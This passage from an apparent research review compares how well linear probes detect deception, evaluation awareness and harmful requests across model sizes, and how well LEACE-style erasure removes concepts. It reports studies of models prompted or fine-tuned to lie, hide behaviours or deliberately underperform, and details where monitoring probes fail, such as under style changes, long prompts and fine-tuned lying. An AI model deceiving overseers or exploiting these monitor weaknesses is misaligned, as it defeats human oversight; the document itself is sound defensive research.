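so doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.86. Unlike the curve for refusal steering in Llama 2, which had three parameters and three points, this one has two parameters and seven points, and no model is more than 0.012 away from it. The other families also follow power laws, but with different slopes. Each doubling multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by only 0.93 in Ministral 3. Fits to the smaller models of a family predicted the error of the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

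Larger models also needed fewer labels. With $D$ labels, the error in Qwen 2.5 is roughly

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The second term is how much of the gap between chance-level error and the best achievable error the probe leaves. The table converts the formula's results to AUROC for three sizes.

| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
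| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula is typically off by 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst, so the table is only approximate, but it suggests that a shortage of labels wouldn't hide an advantage for larger models. The gap between 0.5B and 72B is about 0.19 with 400 labels, close to the number of examples used for the evaluation-awareness probes, and 0.12 with a million.

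Part of the improvement might come from probes having more weights in larger models. A probe that reads every layer has about 21,500 weights in the 0.5B model and 655,000 in the 72B model. But Wu and Wei's simpler last-token probe, which reads a single layer, also followed a power law in each family. Larger models' greater knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation on the truth task. A small model may never have learned where Bruce Darnell served, and then no probe could read the answer from its activations. However, the error also fell with size on the other five tasks, some of which depend much less on obscure facts.

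Qwen 2.5 therefore shows a steady improvement on one set of tasks but not for evaluation awareness, so the model family can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from how the probes were trained and tested. Wu and Wei trained and tested on the same kind of data, while the evaluation-awareness studies took a direction from 203 artificial questions and applied it to very different prompts. Nayan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.707 with that method in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. When they instead trained a logistic regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on others from the same set, it reached 0.996. The information was almost perfectly readable, although it could have included surface cues, so the low scores in the scaling studies mostly reflect how well the direction transfers between datasets. A larger model could contain a clearer signal and still score lower if the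 artificial questions suit it less well.

Deception probes also appear to improve with size, but the evidence is weaker. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, then trained logistic regression probes on the last token to tell the two apart. They used four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Probes did no better than chance at 1.5B, stayed below 70% accuracy in models under 3B, and reached about 80% in Qwen 7B and 14B. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network.

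Doubling the size from 7B to 14B made little difference, whereas the DeepSeek version of the 7B model reached about 90%, so at that size additional training for reasoning mattered more than parameters. The larger models also followed the instruction to deceive more often. Boxo and colleagues classified 66.5% of Qwen 1.5B's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of Qwen 14B's. If those are shares of the arguments meant to be deceptive, and half the examples are honest, a perfect detector would agree with the labels 83% of the time for the small model and 90% for the large one. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which should reduce this mislabelling. Mislabelling alone also can't explain why accuracy at 1.5B was no better than chance.

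They also counted how many directions carried the deception signal by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and repeating until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. Wider streams have more room for overlapping directions, so the count could grow with width even if the model's representation of deception didn't become richer.

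The choice of data can remove the effect of model size. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes were near-perfect on unmodified text in Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B, which left the larger models almost no room to improve on the smallest. The probes failed when the writing style changed.

Probe accuracy can also level off as models grow. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes on Pythia models could identify which of several items in a prompt belonged with the item being asked about. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, then between 0.65 and 0.71 in every model from 1 billion up. Nearly all of the improvement came between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, so the upward slope of a straight line fitted to all the sizes would not mean that accuracy rose steadily.

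### Probe scores and the models' own answers

A probe is most useful when it reveals something that the model's answers don't. Manek compared probe scores with the models' own answers by asking each model to label the SAD prompts as "evaluation" or "deployment". Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B had the best probe scores in their family, but their answers were no better than guessing. The larger Qwen models answered more accurately, although their probe scores were lower. In Gemma 2, both probe scores and answer accuracy fell as the models grew.

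He concludes that the internal signal is generally stronger than the stated one. That is probably right for most of these models, but AUROC and accuracy are on different scales. If the scores in the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% at the best threshold. By this conversion, the probe in Qwen 3B is much more accurate than the model itself, which scored 47.5%. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe and the model are about equal, at 61 to 62%. In Gemma 2 2B, asking the model is more accurate than probing it, at 77% compared with about 69%.

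The answers also come from a single prompt wording and depend on whether the model can follow it. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score in the study, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Its accuracy on the prompts it did answer was near chance, which may reflect its ability to follow instructions more than what it can detect.

Nayan and colleagues avoided the difference in scales by measuring the models' answers with AUROC too. They asked 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts. Models of up to 2 billion parameters performed near chance, and the AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, which can exceed the gain from tenfold more parameters. Across models, the probe score was almost unrelated to how well the answers identified evaluations (rank correlation −0.11), so a high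 probe score didn't identify the models that were best at recognising a test when asked. The answers and the probes were tested on different prompts, which could have weakened the correlation.

The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy doesn't follow a simple trend with model size in other tasks either. Acharya and colleagues found no robust relationship between size and the gap on their letter questions once they accounted for probes that were already close to perfect. When a probe can't improve any further, the gap shrinks as the model's answers get better, even if the model's internal representation hasn't changed.

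Asking a model directly may also reveal more than its output mentions unasked. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios where an AI agent could act against its instructions, and most of the models almost never mentioned that they might be in a test. Monitoring their written output would therefore miss any awareness they had, although the lack of mentions doesn't show that they had any.

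## Whether probes stay accurate when the inputs change

Probes often score higher on larger models when the test examples resemble the training examples, but a probe used as a monitor also has to handle inputs that its builders didn't anticipate. On those inputs, a larger model could help because it may represent deception more clearly, or hurt because it may contain more incidental differences that the probe could learn instead. In a study of Gemma 3, probes on the largest model seemed to be the most fragile, but a follow-up experiment in the same study suggests that much of this fragility came from the choice of layer.

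### Writing style in Gemma 3

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with one asking for a deliberately false answer. For each model, Kumar trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token of the answer. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new questions of the same kind.

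He then added a style instruction to the system prompt and applied the same probe without retraining it. Each model wrote 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
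| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

The probe stayed most accurate at 4B and did no better than guessing at 27B. Kumar's explanation is that the original training pairs had no style instruction, so the probe could learn any incidental difference between honest and deceptive answers, such as their length or the amount of hedging. A style instruction overwrites those differences, and more completely in larger models because they follow it more fully.

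This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Kumar does not report measuring how fully each model adopted the styles. If compliance alone explained the results, the 1B model, which he describes as poor at following style instructions, should have been the most robust, yet it did worse than the 4B model. He also trained a simple text classifier on word frequencies, which should have picked up many stylistic cues. Its AUROC was about 0.56 at 1B and 0.48 at 27B, so word frequencies had very little predictive value even before he changed the style.

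### How much of the recovery came from the layer

To test whether the training data caused the decline, Kumar retrained the 4B and 27B probes on the original answers plus answers in four of the styles (pirate, academic, robotic and poetic). On the other four styles, the new probes had a mean AUROC of 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. He concludes that narrow training data caused all of the decline in the larger models.

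The rise from 0.485 to 0.983 may not be due only to the four extra styles, because the first experiment used layer 27 of the 27B model and the second used layer 34. Kumar also tested an ordinary probe, trained without the extra styles, at layer 34. The table compares mean AUROC on the four styles he kept out of training.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
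| Ordinary probe, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Probe trained with extra styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27B, 0.436 of the total gain of 0.498 was already present before the probe was trained on any styled examples. The extra styles added the remaining 0.062.

The ordinary 4B probe also improved between the two experiments, from 0.778 to 0.916, and its score on the robotic style rose from 0.542 to 0.993. Kumar doesn't explain why. A change of layer could be responsible here too, since the first experiment probed the 4B model close to its last layer. Without an explanation, neither set of 4B scores is a reliable baseline.

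In the second experiment, the ordinary probe averaged 0.910 at 4B and 0.918 at 27B over all eight styles, so the larger model was no longer at a disadvantage even before the extra training. Kumar is probably right that large models aren't inherently harder to monitor when the style changes, but his results don't show that narrow training data caused the difference between sizes.

At both model sizes, the extra styles still removed about three quarters of the remaining gap between the ordinary probe's score and a perfect one. Even this comparison may understate their value, because Kumar chose the new layer during the augmented training, so the styled examples may have helped the ordinary probe too.

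Unstyled data would have been little help in choosing the right layer, because every layer beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 on it in every model. A robust layer and a fragile one could therefore look equally good. Anyone building a monitor would do better to choose the layer using varied inputs. It is unknown whether the same remedy works at 1B and 12B, or in another model family.

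### Instructions to lie and actual lies

The models often failed to lie when instructed to. Depending on the model, between 29 and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers still contained the correct answer. If the probe detected false statements, it should have struggled to separate these answers from the honest ones. Its AUROC hardly changed:

| Answers under the instruction to deceive | 4B | 27B |
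|---|---|---|
| Model appeared to lie | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Model gave the correct answer | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Kumar's check for lies only searched each answer for the expected words, so it counted one answer about World War II as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But mistakes like this can't explain near-perfect scores in both groups. The probe was evidently responding to the instruction to deceive, or to some internal state that the instruction produces.

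*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the model had an instruction to deceive" matches the label "the model lied". If the two instructions are equally common, the agreement is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

where $d$ is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. Gemma 3 27B appeared to lie in 61.6% of its answers under the deceptive instruction. If it never lied under the honest one, the agreement is (1 + 0.616)/2, or about 81%. A probe could therefore identify the instruction perfectly and still be wrong about lying in almost a fifth of cases. In a game where models wrote their own responses, *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that probes trained on such instructions didn't consistently rank lies above honest answers.

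A probe for the intention to deceive would still be useful, since a model that tries to deceive and fails is worth investigating. But these data don't show whether the probes detect an intention or a trace of the system prompt. Kumar suspected that they were detecting the prompt because they already scored above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, so he excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. Training on more styles doesn't separate the two explanations, because every deceptive example in the new styles also had an instruction to give a false answer.

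Two results rule out another explanation, that the probe measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The correlation between the probe's score and this uncertainty was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the related part of the signal lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Kumar built two more datasets for the same models. One contains role-play in which a character deceives someone, and the other contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own kind of deception. The next table shows how each probe scored on the other kinds.

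| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers | Belief contradiction | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | False answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Belief contradiction | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction | False answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
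| Belief contradiction | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. In the clearest example, the role-play probe's score on belief contradiction fell from 0.854 at 4B to 0.222 at 27B. But the average of the six transfer scores rises slightly from 0.53 at 1B to 0.58 at 12B, then drops to 0.42 at 27B, so the claim depends largely on the 27B model. His separate analysis of the same transfers also shows a drop, from 0.711 at 12B to 0.602 at 27B, but these averages are higher and don't match the individual scores.

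"Separate" is also misleading for a score of 0.222, since unrelated directions would score near 0.5. Reversing this probe's sign would give an AUROC of 0.778, not far below the 4B score, so the signal carried over with the opposite sign. As with the reversed evaluation-awareness probes, using the signal would require labelled examples, in this case of the new kind of deception.

A mismatch between layers might have caused the poor transfer, so Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the best layer for each target dataset. The average score fell by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model, which makes a simple layer mismatch an unlikely explanation. But he had chosen those layers using data without a shift, which was a poor guide in the style experiment, so some other layer might still transfer better.

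#### How many directions a probe needs

Probes would transfer more easily if all deception lay along one direction. Kumar tested whether it does by training probes on the first few principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives AUROC on the original false-answer data.

| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
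| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The low scores in the first row don't refute the single-direction hypothesis, although he takes them as a decisive rejection of it. An ordinary linear probe also projects each activation onto a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which might reflect the topic of the question more than deception. The experiment shows that the useful direction combines several components, and the number needed doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size.

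The failed transfers are better evidence that a general detector needs several directions, because a direction that worked almost perfectly on one dataset was often useless on another. Boxo and colleagues' experiment also supports this conclusion, since they could remove dozens of directions before their deception probes failed.

#### The choice of training instruction

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out why probes transfer poorly. Each probe compared activations on the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. They varied the wording of the two prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens the probe read. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

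The results are similar for the 9B and 70B models, which supports the view that data matters more than size. However, these shares describe what makes one probe better than another within a model, so they can't show which model is easier to monitor. The layer's small share seems to conflict with Kumar's results, but Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers in the 9B model and used different test data.

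On ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, a probe with the standard prompts averaged 0.689 on the 9B model, and the best all-round probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797, though this choice used the test results. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each kind of test data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. As with evaluation awareness, the general probes missed much of the available signal.

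In one of the failures, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have flagged the answer because it was honest when the role called for a lie. A probe trained with prompts about outright lying classified the answer correctly.

### Probes on models of 70 billion parameters and more

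The standard prompts come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple facts under honest and dishonest instructions, then tested them on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests, but the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

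The detection rate at a fixed threshold is less certain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The probe originally caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but after the correction it caught 73.2%. So even on a large model, a probe that ranks responses well can miss many deceptive ones at a fixed threshold.

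Cooney and colleagues also tested this type of probe and three other lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. These prompts differed substantially from the simple facts used to train the Goldowsky-Dill probe, so the trend contrasts with the Gemma 3 collapse. But the study ranked models by benchmark performance, not parameter count, and mixed model families.

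Despite the improvement, the probes became less accurate when models were trained to lie rather than prompted to. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and deny it when asked. They kept examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour. The table gives the median results for prompted and trained lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of lies the probe flags and the percentage of honest answers it doesn't flag.

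| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question: "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The first probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but its threshold no longer worked. It also did poorly when one of the hidden behaviours, secretly knowing the user's gender, came from a prompt instead of training, so the kind of lie was at least part of the reason it failed. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is a more likely cause of its decline. All the fine-tuned models were the same size, so these results don't show whether the drop would be smaller in larger models.

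In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that larger models can help probes stay accurate when the inputs change. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from 28 varied sources, then tested them on agents that used software tools while secretly pursuing a second task. The nine models included several sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 397 billion parameters, and of Nemotron-3. In both families, nearly every probe improved with model size, and most scored above 0.90 on the largest models.

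Their test also made it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting only the instruction. The agent's prompt described the hidden task from the start, but they labeled the steps before the agent began working on it as harmless. A probe that responded only to the prompt would flag those steps too and lose accuracy.

The researchers scored each step by adding a question after it, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and comparing the probe's response to "Yes" and "No". Rewording the question changed the AUROC by as much as 0.33 in the 2B Qwen model but by at most 0.06 in models from 9B up. Larger models may simply understand the questions better, but the result is still useful because a monitor is easier to trust when small wording changes don't alter its output.

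Probes kept improving as the training data grew from 3,000 examples to the full set. Better probe designs helped most on Kimi K3, where an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 and two designs that combined information across layers and tokens scored 0.98. Testing only linear probes would have made Kimi K3 look harder to monitor than it was.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with hidden behaviours as well. They tested seven of the fine-tuned models from the Cooney study and one of their own. Their best-known probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, had a median AUROC of 0.908. It scored above 0.90 on five of the eight models, but only 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median of 0.913, so it was unclear on this test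 whether the probe was better than asking the model.

### Probes in production

Developers now use probes on commercial models, where inputs vary in length and subject as well as style. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on using Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

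A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens failed almost completely on long prompts. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 900-token attack. If every attack token scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.99, nearly the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that uses the highest token score would detect the attack, but with so many tokens, a harmless token is likely to score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried several designs between these two.

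| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Highest token scores, 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |

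The window design nearly matched the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. However, the window design still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, and inputs designed to evade detection remain a problem for all these methods. Google has used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini services. The tests don't compare models of different sizes, but they do show that a probe can fail because of how it combines tokens, even when the signal at the relevant tokens is strong.

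Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of a larger system, which limits the harm from the probe's mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model also checks the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of conversations, or about one in every 110 that reached the second stage.

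Despite the low final rate, the probe may not be accurate enough to block conversations by itself. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage lets Anthropic set the probe's threshold low enough to catch more dangerous conversations without refusing every harmless one the probe flags.

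## Concept erasure in models of different sizes

Concept erasure succeeds when a new probe, trained after the edit, can't read the concept. For linear probes, a simple formula guarantees this result at any model size, and the edit takes up a smaller share of a wider residual stream. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and language models are themselves nonlinear, so a model may still be able to use the erased concept.

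### The LEACE edit

The standard linear method is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced. It aims to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the concept with a lower average loss than a classifier that always makes the same prediction. This aim covers any convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

This goal is met exactly when every class has the same mean activation. In terms of covariance, with $z$ marking the class of each example, the condition is

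$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, z) = 0$$

Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average score within a class is its score on that class's mean activation. If the means are equal, the average score is the same for every class. With a convex loss, replacing the scores in each class with their average can't increase the loss, so a classifier that always outputs that average does at least as well.

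Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance they move. For two classes, it can be written as

$$h' = h - \frac{\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations, $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all activations together. The edit moves each activation along the difference of means, but it decides how far to move by reading $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, the probe direction that discounts noise.

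The four labelled activations from the first section show how this works. Their overall mean is (2, 3.5), the difference of means is (3, 4), and $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ points along (1, 1). The formula becomes

$$h' = h - \frac{h_1 + h_2 - 5.5}{7}\,(3, 4)$$

| Activation | Behaviour | After LEACE | After erasing $u$, as in the first section |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | present | (2.5, 3) | (0.16, −0.12) |
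| (3, 6) | present | (1.5, 4) | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| (0, 2) | absent | (1.5, 4) | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| (1, 1) | absent | (2.5, 3) | (0.16, −0.12) |

Both edits make the two class means equal. LEACE moves the activations by an average squared distance of 6.25, compared with 22.26 for the simpler edit. Most of the difference is because the simpler edit sets every probe score to 0, although the average score was 4. Setting the scores to 4 instead would reduce its average squared distance to 6.26. The remaining difference is tiny here but can be much larger when the activations vary a lot within each class.

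### One dimension out of thousands

With $k$ classes, LEACE has to remove the difference between each class mean and the overall mean. These differences sum to zero when weighted by class frequency, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions, whatever the width of the residual stream. Erasing a two-class concept therefore removes one dimension, whether the residual stream has 2,048 or 8,192.

A single direction is a smaller share of the width in a larger model, but erasing it can still have side effects if the activations vary a lot along it or later layers use it heavily. Side effects also come from interference between features and from real correlations in the data. Gender correlates with profession, for example, so removing one may remove part of the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, addresses this by preserving the covariance between the activations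 and a chosen task label. However, the user has to know in advance which label to protect.

LEACE can also leave the concept recoverable. Suppose the first of two numbers in an activation is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. The second is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. Women are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the four groups are equally common, both genders have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Gender can still be recovered by multiplying the two numbers, since the product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

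A later MLP could compute this product and add it to the residual stream, where an ordinary linear probe would predict gender perfectly. This differs from self-repair because the erasure never removed the information from the activations.

In the same example, the linear guarantee means that no linear classifier has a lower convex loss than a constant guess, but a straight line that separates one of the four points from the other three still classifies 75% of people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that AUROC can differ from 0.5 too when the means are equal. The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. Among nurses alone, the second number reveals gender, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats erasure within each task category as a separate requirement.

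### Erasing parts of speech at every layer

Because later layers can rebuild an erased concept, Belrose and colleagues also developed "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. They used it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. With 18 part-of-speech tags, the edit removes up to 17 dimensions at each layer. They tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and the original LLaMA models with 7 billion to 30 billion.

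Scrubbing raised next-token prediction loss far more than erasing randomly chosen dimensions did. This is good evidence that a few dimensions can matter a lot even in a wide model. Seventeen dimensions are only 0.4% of LLaMA 7B's width and 0.3% of LLaMA 30B's.

The random control doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing grammatical information. A few random dimensions out of thousands usually contain little of the activations' variation. The part-of-speech dimensions may contain much more, so removing them may do more damage simply because it changes the activations more. A control that changed the activations by the same amount would better separate this effect from the loss of grammatical information.

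The experiment is also a poor test of whether erasure harms large models less. Scrubbing edits the stream once per layer, so it makes 12 edits in Pythia 160M, each removing 2.2% of the width, and 36 in Pythia 12B, each removing 0.3%. Any difference in loss between the two models would reflect both these differences in editing and how much each model uses grammar. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used base models from 2023 and erased only one concept, which is central to writing any text.

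### Leakage from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters

In *MANCE*, the broadest recent comparison, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts from 13 models: gender in short biographies, the safety of answers, and sycophancy. For each model, they took activations from halfway through the layers, applied LEACE, and trained a small neural network to recover the concept. The table gives the network's accuracy for 11 of the models, in percentage points above always guessing the more common class.

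| Model | Gender | Safety | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 17.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.3 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.9 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 17.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
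| Mistral 7B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 36.9 |

After LEACE, the network could still detect the concept in most cases. Its accuracy fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of 13 models and three concepts.

Leakage shows no consistent trend with model size. Gender leakage nearly doubles from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, but from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger, it falls while sycophancy leakage rises. Among models with 3 billion parameters, sycophancy leakage is at chance in Qwen 2.5 but 34.5 points above chance in Llama 3.2. These results suggest that concept and model family matter more than size.

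Some of the zeros are probably failures of the test. In Gemma 3 12B, the network recovered no gender information after LEACE, but when Avitan and colleagues removed up to two more directions, accuracy rose to 6.7 points above chance. Removing directions can't add information, so the first network must have missed some. Every model got the same network and the same short training run, which may suit some models' activations better than others, and this could explain part of the variation in the table.

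LEACE did little harm to the other information that Avitan and colleagues checked. For each erased concept, they trained a second probe on a related one, such as profession when gender was erased. The second probe's accuracy changed by less than half a point in most models, and the largest losses were about a point. But this test measures only one preserved concept at a time, and only through a probe.

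### Removing the nonlinear traces

Linear erasure leaves differences in how the classes spread around their shared mean. After applying LEACE, Avitan and colleagues removed the two directions along which this spread differs most. This brought average leakage close to zero for sycophancy but lowered it only from about 20 points to 15 for gender.

Their full method, MANCE++, then trains a neural network to detect what is left of the concept and moves each activation in a direction that weakens the network's prediction. Each activation can move only along directions in which similar natural activations already vary, and each step is at most 10% of the average distance to those activations. The method repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eighth round. In 37 of the 39 combinations, it lost at most 3 points on the preserved concept, and leakage averaged almost zero.

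That figure is somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues measured every round on the test data and reported the one with the least leakage among those within the limit, so chance makes the reported leakage look lower. A different kind of classifier might also find traces that their network missed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its own erasure method for this problem by using three kinds of classifier to try to recover the concept from the edited activations. On the biographies, all three came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority guess for gender. On a second dataset, the most successful classifier was about 7 points above the majority guess.

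Thorough nonlinear erasure may also require removing more than $k-1$ dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested a method that projects the data onto fewer dimensions. The concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remained. The advantage of a wide residual stream is therefore less certain when the erasure must stop nonlinear classifiers too.

Larger models might still separate concepts more cleanly, which would make them easier to edit. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports results consistent with this. When its method erased gender from the biographies, GPT-2 lost about as much information about profession as the older BERT did, while LLaMA and DeepSeek lost less. When profession labels guided the edit, profession could be predicted from DeepSeek's activations almost as accurately after gender was erased as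 before. However, the four models come from different developers, so the improvement can't be attributed to size. The method can also change the number of dimensions in the activations, in which case the edited activations can't be put back into the model as they are.

### What erasure does to a model's decisions

Probe results don't show whether a model stops using the concept. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions by giving models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender and asking whether to interview the candidate. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple prompts. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

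Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 24B. They used a separate artificial dataset to find one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, and moved every activation along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. The difference in interview rates typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a clue that would remain if names were removed from the CV.

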